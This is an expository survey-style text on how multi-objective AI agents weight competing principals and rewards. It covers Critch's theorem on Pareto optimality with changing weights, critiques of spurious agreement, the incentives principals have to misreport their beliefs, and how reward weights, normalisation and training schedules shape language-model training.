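A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of expected utilities cannot follow this policy, because once it has seen the colour, each way of dividing the cake scores the same whether the cake is red or green. With weight r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob, giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r).

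- If r is below 1/3, Bob gets every cake, and Alice expects 0.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits, and both expect 20.
- If r is above 2/3, Alice gets every cake, and Bob expects 0.

At r = 1/3, splitting the cake scores the same as giving it all to Bob, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Alice would never get more than half the cake, so she could expect at most 20. The same is true of Bob at r = 2/3. So for every value of r, at least one of them does worse than under the bet.

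Fixed weights work if the robot applies them only once, to whole policies, before it sees the cake. Equal weights then give the bet a score of 27 and splitting a score of 20. Fixed weights fail when the robot reapplies them after an observation, as they did when the procrastinator in the previous section reapplied equal weights each morning.

### The theorem and the imagined coin

In Critch's theorem, the current weight on principal j is

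wj × Pj(observations so far, given the agent's actions so far)

where wj is the starting weight and Pj is the probability under principal j's beliefs. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities. It calculates each principal's expected utility from that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the agent has seen. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it does this at every step for some starting weights.

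Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, the weights are swapped and Bob gets it.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove the theorem by turning the two principals' problems into one.

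1. The agent may choose between policies at random before it starts, so the supporting-line argument from the section on fixed weights applies. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises w1 E1 + w2 E2 for some weights, where E1 and E2 are the utilities that the two principals expect from the whole policy.
2. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on Alice with probability w1 and on Bob with probability w2. If it lands on Alice, the world works as she believes and only her utility counts. If it lands on Bob, the world works as he believes and only his utility counts. A policy's expected utility in this imagined world is w1 E1 + w2 E2, so the policies from step 1 are the best policies for a single, ordinary decision problem.
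3. In an ordinary decision problem, the best policy makes the best choice after every possible sequence of observations, given how likely each state of the world then is.
4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on Alice is proportional to w1 times the probability she gave to the observations. After a red cake, it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

The changing weights are therefore the agent's probabilities about the imaginary coin, up to a common scale. Because of this coin, the agent uses the same number to answer who is right about the world and whose wishes should count, which people normally treat as separate questions.

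The theorem covers any number of principals. It requires a finite number of steps, an agent that remembers everything it has observed and done, and principals who agree on which actions and observations are possible. Utilities may depend on the whole course of events and need not be sums of rewards. If the principals share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the ratios between them never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

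The words "exactly when" need qualifying if a starting weight is zero, because the result may then be only weakly Pareto optimal, as with ordinary objectives. Critch's definition requires only weak Pareto optimality, but Critch and Russell use the stricter definition.

### How much disagreement it takes

Changing the weights does not always change what the robot does. If Alice's current weight is a and Bob's is b, giving her the whole cake beats splitting it only if 30a is greater than 20a + 20b, so a must be more than twice b. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure the cake is red and Bob is 60% sure it is green. If their weights start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.30 and Bob's becomes 0.20. Giving Alice everything then scores 9, splitting scores 10, and giving Bob everything scores 6, so the robot splits the cake. Alice and Bob would both want this, because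 betting the whole cake on its color is worth only 18 to each of them, while splitting it is worth 20.

Small disagreements add up if the robot keeps making observations. Suppose it divides a series of cakes. Alice believes that each cake independently has a 60% chance of being red, and Bob believes the chance is 40%. If the first two cakes are red, Alice's weight is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times Bob's, so she gets all of the second cake. Both prefer this arrangement in advance, since each expects 20.4 from the second cake instead of 20.

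If 60 of the first 100 cakes are red, Alice's weight is about 3,300 times Bob's. Among later cakes, green ones would have to outnumber red ones by 19 before Bob got even half a cake again. As with the schedule for different discount factors, a weight ratio that starts at 1 can eventually amount to strict priority. Here, however, the observations determine who gets priority, so nobody can know at the start who it will be.

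### Choosing the starting weights

Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal. With the original 90% beliefs, the cake example has five possible results, apart from ties.

| Starting weight on Alice | Who gets a red cake | Who gets a green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
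| Below 0.05 | Bob | Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Both, half each | Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | Alice | Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | Alice | Both, half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | Alice | Alice | 30 | 0 |

The middle range is wide, so Alice and Bob don't have to agree on a precise number to get the bet. But the theorem gives them no reason to prefer the middle row to any other.

It also ignores what each principal could get by refusing the deal. If Bob has another offer worth 28, he will reject the bet, which is worth 27 to him. Alice could offer him the second row, but this would reduce her expected utility from 27 to 18. An even chance of the second and third rows would be worth 28 to Bob and 22.5 to Alice. That mixture lies on a flat stretch of the front, so the weights cannot select it. Critch suggests altering the utilities slightly to curve the front, as Lu and colleagues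 did with ordinary objectives.

### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20% chance of failing and taking the agent to a neighbouring square. They computed the policy in advance with a standard planning algorithm and ran it in both kinds of world.

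In the world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second principal's weight by 0.8 and left the first principal's weight unchanged. After eight successes, the second principal's relative weight had fallen to 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal's weight fell to zero because that principal had given failure no chance, and the agent went to goal 2.

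A weight that reaches zero stays at zero, because every later update multiplies it. If the first principal had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, the same slip would have cut that principal's relative weight to one twentieth of its previous value, and about 14 successful moves in a row would have restored it. Principals who agree to use such an agent therefore have good reason not to rule anything out completely.

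Desai and colleagues also simulated the rest of the run 100 times at each step, using the losing principal's beliefs, to estimate how much reward that principal would expect. In the world without slips, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first principal's expected reward collapsed after the first move. At these points, the losing principal might want to end the cooperation, but the theorem assumes that the agent continues anyway.

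The experiment confirms that the agent behaves as the theorem predicts, but it tests little else. The agent always knew its position, and both principals' models were exact and known in advance. For this reason, one of the paper's reviewers objected that the work was planning and not reinforcement learning (NIPS, 2018).

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to splitting the cake, but only because they disagree about the colour. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls an agreement *spurious* if people share a preference for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it, while the other treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to change almost nothing. Mongin argues that their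 agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, because preferences count only through the reasons behind them, and here those reasons conflict.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to dying, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. At 85%, the expected value of fighting is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. But they can't both be right about their chances, and if the chances are even, the expected value for each is −2.

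The cake bet has the same structure with lower stakes. If Alice and Bob both believed that the chance of a red cake was q, the bet would be worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. These add up to 30, so at least one of them would expect 15 or less and would rather have half a cake. The bet therefore fails a test for agreements under uncertainty. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes that everyone must prefer the option, and that there must be some shared belief under which everyone would still prefer it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler reason that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes cannot, so a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs deserves less respect than one that depends on different tastes.

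Mongin shows that in the standard theory of subjective probability, two people with different beliefs and opposite preferences between some pair of outcomes always have infinitely many spurious agreements. These agreements also explain an older impossibility theorem. Under mild technical conditions, if people's beliefs differ, a group with a single probability distribution and a single utility function can respect all unanimous preferences only if one member dictates the group's beliefs or its utilities. Under the stricter version of the Pareto principle, the group can't do so at all.

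Critch's agent avoids dictatorship by giving up the single probability distribution. With equal starting weights, it values giving the whole cake to either Alice or Bob at 15, and splitting it at 20. The bet always ends with one of them getting the whole cake, yet the agent values the bet at 27. At the start, it therefore prefers the bet to splitting, even though it ranks both of the bet's possible results below splitting. Someone who thinks a group agent should be as coherent as a rational person will count this against the theorem's version of Pareto optimality.

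### Averaging beliefs instead

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the single probability distribution and weaken the Pareto condition. They require the group to respect unanimous indifference only between options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with belief weights that add up to 1. Making all the weights positive requires further conditions.

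With equal weights for Alice and Bob, the group gives a red cake a 50% chance, and the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If the robot divides a series of cakes, the group's beliefs still change. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each person's beliefs by the probability that person gave to the observations, as in Critch's theorem. After a long run of red cakes, the robot would rely almost entirely on Alice's predictions because they had been more accurate, but it would still give Bob half of every cake.

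The drawback is that Alice and Bob each expect 20 from this robot, when they could have had another from which each would expect 27. Critch and Russell care about this difference because people may never build a shared system they find unattractive. They mainly worry that two nations could fail to agree on a joint AI system and race to build separate ones, leaving less time to make either safe.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch described the theorem as partly a negative result and did not claim that agents ought to follow it. Critch warned that people might agree to an arrangement that looks excellent to all of them and then do very badly because their beliefs were wrong. Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and getting people to cooperate at all, and thinks nobody has yet found the right balance. Filan objected that stock markets also reward people who predict well and seem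 to be stable institutions. Critch replied that the Occupy Wall Street protests were a revolt against the concentration of wealth that this produces.

Averaging people's probabilities can mislead when they hold private information, as an example from Mongin shows. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Each then states how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other ball is white too. If both say 10%, any average of their answers is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

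*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related criticism that the condition used by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can force the group to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

Later work in economics has mostly extended the impossibility. One idea is to let each person hold a set of plausible probabilities instead of just one, and to count an option as better only if it is better under all of them. Nakamura (2025) explains in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that a planner of the same kind can then give everyone positive weight only if the sets overlap. If Alice thinks the chance of red is between 60% and 90%, and Bob thinks it is between 40% and 65%, the planner can use the range 60% to 65%.

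Nakamura extends this to people who consider some probabilities more plausible than others. The planner must then ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. For example, if Alice and Bob both accept anything from 40% to 70%, but Alice finds 56% most plausible and Bob 55%, the planner has to ignore one of them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second unanimity condition, under which a group can respect everyone's preferences only if they all share one exact probability distribution.

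### When the agent knows more than its principals

Another objection, from Pitis, is that if the agent has better information than the people it serves, the bargain produces poor results by the agent's own estimate. Pitis therefore argues that effort should go into bringing the probabilities together. If the robot knows that the bakery makes equal numbers of red and green cakes, the bet is actually worth 15 to each person, and splitting is worth 20. A robot that follows Critch's theorem still settles the bet, because the formula uses only Alice's and Bob's probabilities.

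A long series of cakes makes the problem worse. If Alice expects 60% of the cakes to be red, Bob expects 40%, and the true figure is 50%, they are equally wrong. Yet there is a 92% chance that one of them gets the whole hundredth cake, just because the colours have not come out exactly even. Each can actually expect about 15.4 from that cake.

The robot could tell Alice and Bob what it knows before they settle on a policy, and if both believed it, they would no longer want to bet. But the theorem already assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, and still does not wish to change their mind. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people in this position cannot disagree if they started from the same prior beliefs, so the theorem applies only to disagreements that come from different priors.

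Critch told Filan that people probably have different priors, because their genes and cultures differ, but doubted that they often fully understand their disagreements. For example, two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy will cause distress and never discover that they mean different things by "distress". More conversation could remove such a disagreement, but the agent would permanently reduce one side's weight because of it.

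Critch also suggests that if Bob has seen something Alice has not, she might accept a lower starting weight in return for hearing about it. The theorem does not specify how large this reduction should be or provide a mechanism for the exchange.

### Why principals might misreport

So far, the robot has had accurate information about what Alice and Bob believe. In practice, they would have to tell it, and the cake example shows that the method does not always discourage lying. One reviewer, in comments published by NIPS, thought that it does, since principals gain weight by supplying a model that predicts well.

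Suppose Alice tells the robot that she thinks red and green equally likely, although she is really 90% sure of red. Bob answers honestly. After a red cake, the weights are 0.25 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, so she still gets all of it. After a green cake, they are 0.25 and 0.45. Bob's weight is now less than twice hers, so the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to him. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18 by his.

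Bob can do the same. In each cell of the table, the first number is what Alice really expects, and the second is what Bob really expects.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each person gains by claiming to be unsure, whatever the other does. If both do so, the robot always splits the cake, and they lose the advantage the changing weights were supposed to give them. The table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people's individual incentives lead to a result that is worse for both.

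Critch lists two further ways to cheat. A principal can exaggerate the value of walking away to get a higher starting weight, or report false beliefs that make the agent's decisions seem to matter more to them than they do. Another reviewer objected that even honest principals may find it hard to state their beliefs precisely enough for the agent to use. The reviewer also expected many people to reject a Pareto optimal arrangement that favours the other side and choose a fairer one, even if it leaves both sides with less.

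## Finding the numbers by hand tuning, elicitation and learning

The methods described so far start from numbers that someone chose, usually by trial and error. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning experts used trial and error.

### Hand tuning

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, ran a small search of this kind. Their agent is a language model that solves maths problems and can call a program to do calculations. It gets one reward for correct answers and another for making few calls. They trained the agent with five different weightings of these rewards and tested it on the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark.

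| Weight on accuracy | Weight on few calls | Problems solved | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 71.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 78.2% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 80.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 78.7% | 1.1 |

They recommend a weight of 0.5 to 0.6 on accuracy. The last row is odd, because more weight on accuracy produced a less accurate agent. This cannot happen if the agent maximises the weighted sum exactly, because any policy it switches to when the weight on accuracy rises must be at least as accurate as the old one, if nothing else in the comparison has changed. The drop is six or seven problems out of 500, so it may be chance. Imperfect training could also explain it, as could a ranking step in their method that gives the weights only a minor role. A designer who tunes by hand can't easily tell these causes apart and may adjust the weights in response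 to noise.

Tuning gets harder as the number of rewards grows. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, hand-tuned the weights for a model that transcribes document pages. Its reward has 34 terms in 16 groups, and the group weights always add up to 1. When the team moved the formula term into its own group, the term's effective weight fell to a quarter, even though the team had not decided to make formulas less important.

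Some faults look like bad weights but have another cause. Rangapur and colleagues tested every term on constructed answers before training and found that an empty page can receive a quarter of the total if a term returns a middling score when there is nothing to compare. They fixed this by making such terms return zero, which no change of weights would have achieved.

### Scale and spread

As the delivery robot example showed, a weight is meaningful only relative to the unit of its objective. In language-model training, the weight's effect also depends on how much the reward varies. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt. It adds up each answer's weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly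 training makes that answer more or less likely.

Only differences within the group matter, so if all the answers earn the same safety reward, safety has no influence on that update, whatever its weight. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a reward that varies widely can dominate even when the others have substantial weights. In one of the training runs by Rangapur and colleagues, the formatting term came to influence the ranking of answers most within ten steps. The table term's contribution halved, and the model got worse at tables. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports a milder case in speech synthesis, where the reward with the larger spread improved faster.

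A popular remedy is to normalise each reward separately before applying the weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each reward's group average, divides by its standard deviation, and then computes the weighted sum. The paper tests this on a task in which a model learns to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table applies both methods to four possible answers, with equal weights.

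| Answer | Correctness | Format | Sum of raw rewards | Sum of normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Right, bad format | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong, good format | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

With raw rewards, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, but after normalisation a right answer in a bad format scores the same as a wrong answer in a good format. The standard deviations are 3 for correctness and 0.5 for format, so dividing by them turns equal weights into weights of 1/3 and 2 on the raw rewards. To keep the original trade-off, a designer would have to multiply each weight by its reward's standard deviation, which gives 3 and 0.5.

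Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove the general rule that, if the averages and standard deviations are treated as constants, training on normalised rewards is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the raw rewards, with each weight divided by its reward's standard deviation. In practice, the standard deviations change as the model learns. A format reward that half the answers earn has a standard deviation of 0.5, but one that 99% of answers earn has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the designer normalises over a whole batch of prompts, the effective weight on format rises about fivefold as the model learns to produce it.

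### What separate normalisation gains and loses

Liu and colleagues had a different reason for normalising separately. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each is scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because the gap between their totals and the standard deviation GRPO divides by both double. Normalising each reward separately gives advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so the better answer has more influence.

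On the tool-calling task, their method raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. The two methods had the same nominal weights but different effective ones, which confounds the comparison. A shift of weight towards format could explain the better formatting but not the gain in accuracy, which suggests that training itself improved. Other teams have adopted the method, for example to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

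Normalisation failed for Rangapur and colleagues, whose reward includes twelve penalties that are zero unless something goes wrong. If one answer in a group of eight gets a penalty, normalisation places it 2.65 standard deviations below the average, whether the penalty was 0.05 or 1. Small penalties gained as much influence as the scores they were meant to protect. The model learned to leave out formatting to avoid the formatting penalty, and its formatting score collapsed. The team instead kept hand-tuned weights and added a rule with the opposite effect, which cuts a group's weight by up to 70% when its scores stop varying.

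Correlation between rewards can also make an objective appear to matter more than its weight suggests. Suppose correctness and brevity are normalised rewards with weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of the total with brevity is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and with correctness it is 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15. Brevity therefore appears to matter about 70% as much as correctness, although its weight is only 30% as large. Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues note that correlation calls for no correction if the designer wants to maximise a weighted sum of the raw rewards.

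They also tested a correction that makes the rewards uncorrelated before adding them. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it makes the smaller effective weight negative whenever the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a maths task where correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, the effective weights were 2.94 and −2.01, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. A negative weight also removes the guarantee of Pareto optimality. On tool calling with three or four rewards, the correction raised the training reward by almost 4% but did not improve accuracy on new problems.

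*SAW* measures a reward's variation by its standard deviation divided by its mean. This ratio does not depend on the reward's unit, but it does depend on the zero point. For example, a reward that is 0 or 1 equally often has a ratio of 1, and adding 1 to both values reduces the ratio to one third.

El Mabsout and colleagues fix the scale in advance instead. The designer expresses each objective as a number from 0, complete failure, to 1, complete success. A *power mean*, which gives lower numbers more influence, replaces the weighted sum. With p = −2 and two objectives, a combined score of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.38 on each objective, whereas a plain average of 0.5 can come from scores of 1 and 0. (They give 0.38 as the minimum for a combined score of 0.9, but their formula gives 0.82.) The designer no longer chooses weights but has to choose p and decide what counts as complete success.

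### Asking people for trade-offs

The most direct way to elicit weights is to ask how much of one objective a person would give up for a unit of another. If the delivery robot's owner would give up 0.9 units of speed for one unit of safety, the weights are 0.53 on speed and 0.47 on safety. One answer is enough to determine both weights, but few people can think in units of discounted harm.

Comparing concrete plans is easier. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety, and suppose the designer asks the owner two questions.

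1. Should the robot creep through the square or take the lane? The owner says creep. Creeping must therefore score higher, so 7.29w − 1.22(1 − w) > 5.90w, which means that w is above 0.468.
2. Should it creep or dash? The owner again says creep. This requires 7.29w − 1.22(1 − w) > 9w − 4.5(1 − w), so w is below 0.657.

Creeping is the best of the three plans throughout this range, so the designer can choose it without asking more questions. But the designer can't yet tell which plan is second best, because the lane is better than dashing if w is below 0.592 and worse if w is above it. A designer who worries about imperfect training should therefore ask a third question, whether the owner prefers the lane or a dash.

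Comparisons also remove the problem of units. If the designer measured harm in units one tenth the size, the owner would give the same answers, and the range for w would become 0.898 to 0.950, which describes the same trade-off as before.

Sometimes no weights fit the owner's answers. If the owner prefers both the lane and the dash to creeping, w would have to be both below 0.468 and above 0.657. Either one answer is a mistake or the owner's preferences don't follow a weighted sum.

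People make mistakes when they answer, so designers usually treat answers as evidence rather than as strict limits on the weights. The standard *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that a person picks the first option with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its lead in score. At w = 0.6, creeping leads the lane by 0.34, so the owner would choose it 58% of the time. At w = 0.2, it trails by 0.70, but the owner would still choose it 33% of the time. One answer in favour of creeping therefore less than doubles the odds that w is 0.6 rather than 0.2. The designer can learn more from each answer by asking about plans whose scores differ more under the weights being compared.

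### Learning the objectives from comparisons

The robot's owner had reward functions for speed and safety. An objective such as passenger comfort may have no formula, in which case the agent has to learn the objective as well as the weights.

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) do this by asking a teacher to make each comparison under a stated weighting. For example, the teacher sees two short stretches of driving and says which is better if safety has a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3. A neural network learns one reward per objective so that the weighted sums predict the teacher's answers. The agent then learns a policy that takes the weights as an input, so the user still has to choose them.

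Mu and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards match the teacher's preferences perfectly, maximising them gives the optimal policy. In tests on energy management and highway driving, their agent outperformed one trained on the true rewards. The learned rewards cannot describe the task better than the true ones, so the advantage presumably comes from easier training. The main difficulty is that the teacher must judge what a weighting such as 0.7 and 0.3 implies, which people find hard.

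*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* asks an expert to compare runs without any weights, but allows the answer that two runs are incomparable. In its model, the expert is more likely to prefer a run when its total advantage over all objectives is larger, and more likely to call two runs incomparable when the advantages on different objectives diverge more. If one run is 3 units better on speed and 2 units worse on safety, the expert answers "incomparable" about 90% of the time under typical parameter settings (1 for sensitivity to conflict, 0.5 for indifference and 0 for incomparability).

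From these answers, the agent can recover the sum of the objectives, but not always each objective. With two objectives, it can recover them up to their names and the strength of the conflict between them. With three, the ambiguity is worse. A run that gains 3 on one objective and nothing on the others has the same total and the same spread as a run that gains 2 on two objectives and loses 1 on the third. The expert's answers have the same probabilities in both cases, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

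The learned objectives may therefore be blends of the true ones. If a designer puts all the weight on the first learned objective, the resulting weights on the true objectives could be −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the agent would benefit from harming something the expert cares about.

The paper's main theorem limits this damage when the learned model predicts the expert's answers exactly and the designer has not underestimated the expert's sensitivity to conflict. Under these conditions, equal weights on the learned objectives lead to the same policies as equal weights on the true ones. Weights close enough to equal always lead to a Pareto optimal policy. For three objectives, they must be less than 0.408 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in straight-line distance. For weights farther away, the theorem bounds how much another policy could improve all three objectives at once, as a share of the widest range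 of any objective.

| Weights on the learned objectives | Distance from equal weights | Largest possible improvement on all three |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.33 | None |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.57 | 12% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.82 | 25% |

With two objectives, any policy selected by a weighting of the learned objectives is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones. With more than three, this is guaranteed only for weights near equality, and the permitted distance from equal weights shrinks to 0.289 for four objectives. Even where the guarantee holds, the policy may favour a different objective from the one the designer meant to emphasise. Asking about one objective at a time would avoid this, and so would stating the weights, as Mu and colleagues do, because a comparison with all the weight on safety is only about safety.

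### Leaving the weights open

A designer can also collect the data first and choose the weights later. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, calculates how much extra data this requires. The task has finitely many states and actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The agent must be able to use one set of simulator data to produce a policy within ε of the best for any nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

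Data that is good enough for each objective separately may not be enough for a weighted combination of them. In Wang's example, three actions give rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The third action is best whenever each objective's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, even though it is not the best action for either objective alone.

Wang proves that the number of simulator steps required in the worst case grows as

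S × A × H³/ε² × min(S, 1 + ln m)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, m the number of objectives and H = 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms of the other quantities. For a single objective, the last factor is 1. For ten objectives it is about 3.3 and for a hundred about 5.6, and it never exceeds the number of states. The closest earlier bounds grew in proportion to m, so ten objectives would have needed ten times the data.

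Keeping the weights open thus adds little to the data needed, compared with the other requirements. Halving ε quadruples the data, and doubling H multiplies it by eight. The result applies only to weighted sums, and it counts simulator steps but not the computation needed to find a policy once someone has chosen the weights. It also relies on a simulator that can start from any state, which a robot on a real street does not have.

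### Fixed mixes in language-model training

Much of the recent work on reward weights concerns language models. Developers combine rewards for correctness with others for safety, format, length or the number of tool calls, and according to *SAW*, they normally keep the weights fixed. These weights often have less effect than their sizes suggest. Lu and colleagues compared their training schedules with three fixed mixes. The table gives their results for an eight-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on maths problems, averaged over the best versions from each run.

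| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% | 701 | 0.962 |
| 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 83.2% | 687 | 0.935 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

Halving the weight on accuracy did not make the model less accurate. The mix with the most weight on brevity produced the shortest answers, but the differences were small.

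Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers to problems from the AIME competition changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain that brevity is easier to learn than correctness, so a model learns it much faster.

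Thresholds would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time with a long answer and 20% of the time with a short one. If the weight on length is v, long answers score 0.6 on average and short ones score 0.2 + v. Short answers score higher whenever v is above 0.4, so lowering v from 1 to 0.5 changes nothing, but lowering it to 0.25 makes the model switch to long answers. Fixed weights cause the same kind of jump between corners of the Pareto front.

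Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. In the example above, a short answer now scores 0.2 + 0.2v, so the long answer scores higher for any v up to 1. With their separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of overlong answers. The new reward encodes a different preference, in which a short wrong answer is worth nothing. If the developer values brevity only in correct answers, the new reward matches that preference better than any weight on the old reward could.

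### Training schedules and their proofs

Training schedules usually shift effort away from objectives the model has already mastered. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), for example, starts from prescribed weights and adjusts the training signal as rewards approach their maximum.

Lu and colleagues' second schedule starts from equal weights. At each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by a factor that grows with the agreement between that objective's gradient and the sum of all the gradients, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In their run, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With the training algorithm GRPO, the model matched the 83.6% accuracy of the best fixed mix, while its answers averaged 650 tokens instead of 831. With another algorithm, RLOO, answers were shorter and clearer than with any fixed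 mix, but accuracy was 82.0%, against 83.0% for the best fixed mix.

By the theorem for this schedule, the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the sum of the step sizes converges, so no weight can collapse to zero. The bound can be loose, however. With three objectives, gradients no longer than 1 and step sizes that add up to 1, weights that start equal could still reach a ratio of e⁶, or about 400. The theorem does not show that the final policy is Pareto optimal or that the final weights match anyone's preference.

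Their other schedule multiplies the whole reward by a common factor, so it cannot change the balance between objectives. In the standard GRPO formula it should have almost no effect, since dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. Lu and colleagues report that accuracy under GRPO went from 83.2% to 85.0% with one set of weights and to 82.5% with another. Unless their version of GRPO omits the division, these differences probably come from variation between runs.

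Li and colleagues use a smoothed version of this factor in the first stage of training their tool-using agent. They prove that this stage eventually finds every policy that some fixed weights can reach, if training covers the whole range of weights densely and nearly maximises each weighted sum. The procedure does not ensure this coverage, because a common factor leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged.

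The second stage ranks a group of attempts at the same problem by Pareto dominance. Attempts that no other attempt dominates come first, those that only first-ranked attempts dominate come second, and so on. The weights affect only the order within a rank. For example, a correct attempt with three tool calls and a wrong attempt with one call share a rank because each is better on one objective. The weights then slightly favour one of them. Li and colleagues prove that this stage converges to policies at which no small change both improves all the objectives and increases the quantity that training maximises. These policies can still be far from Pareto optimal.

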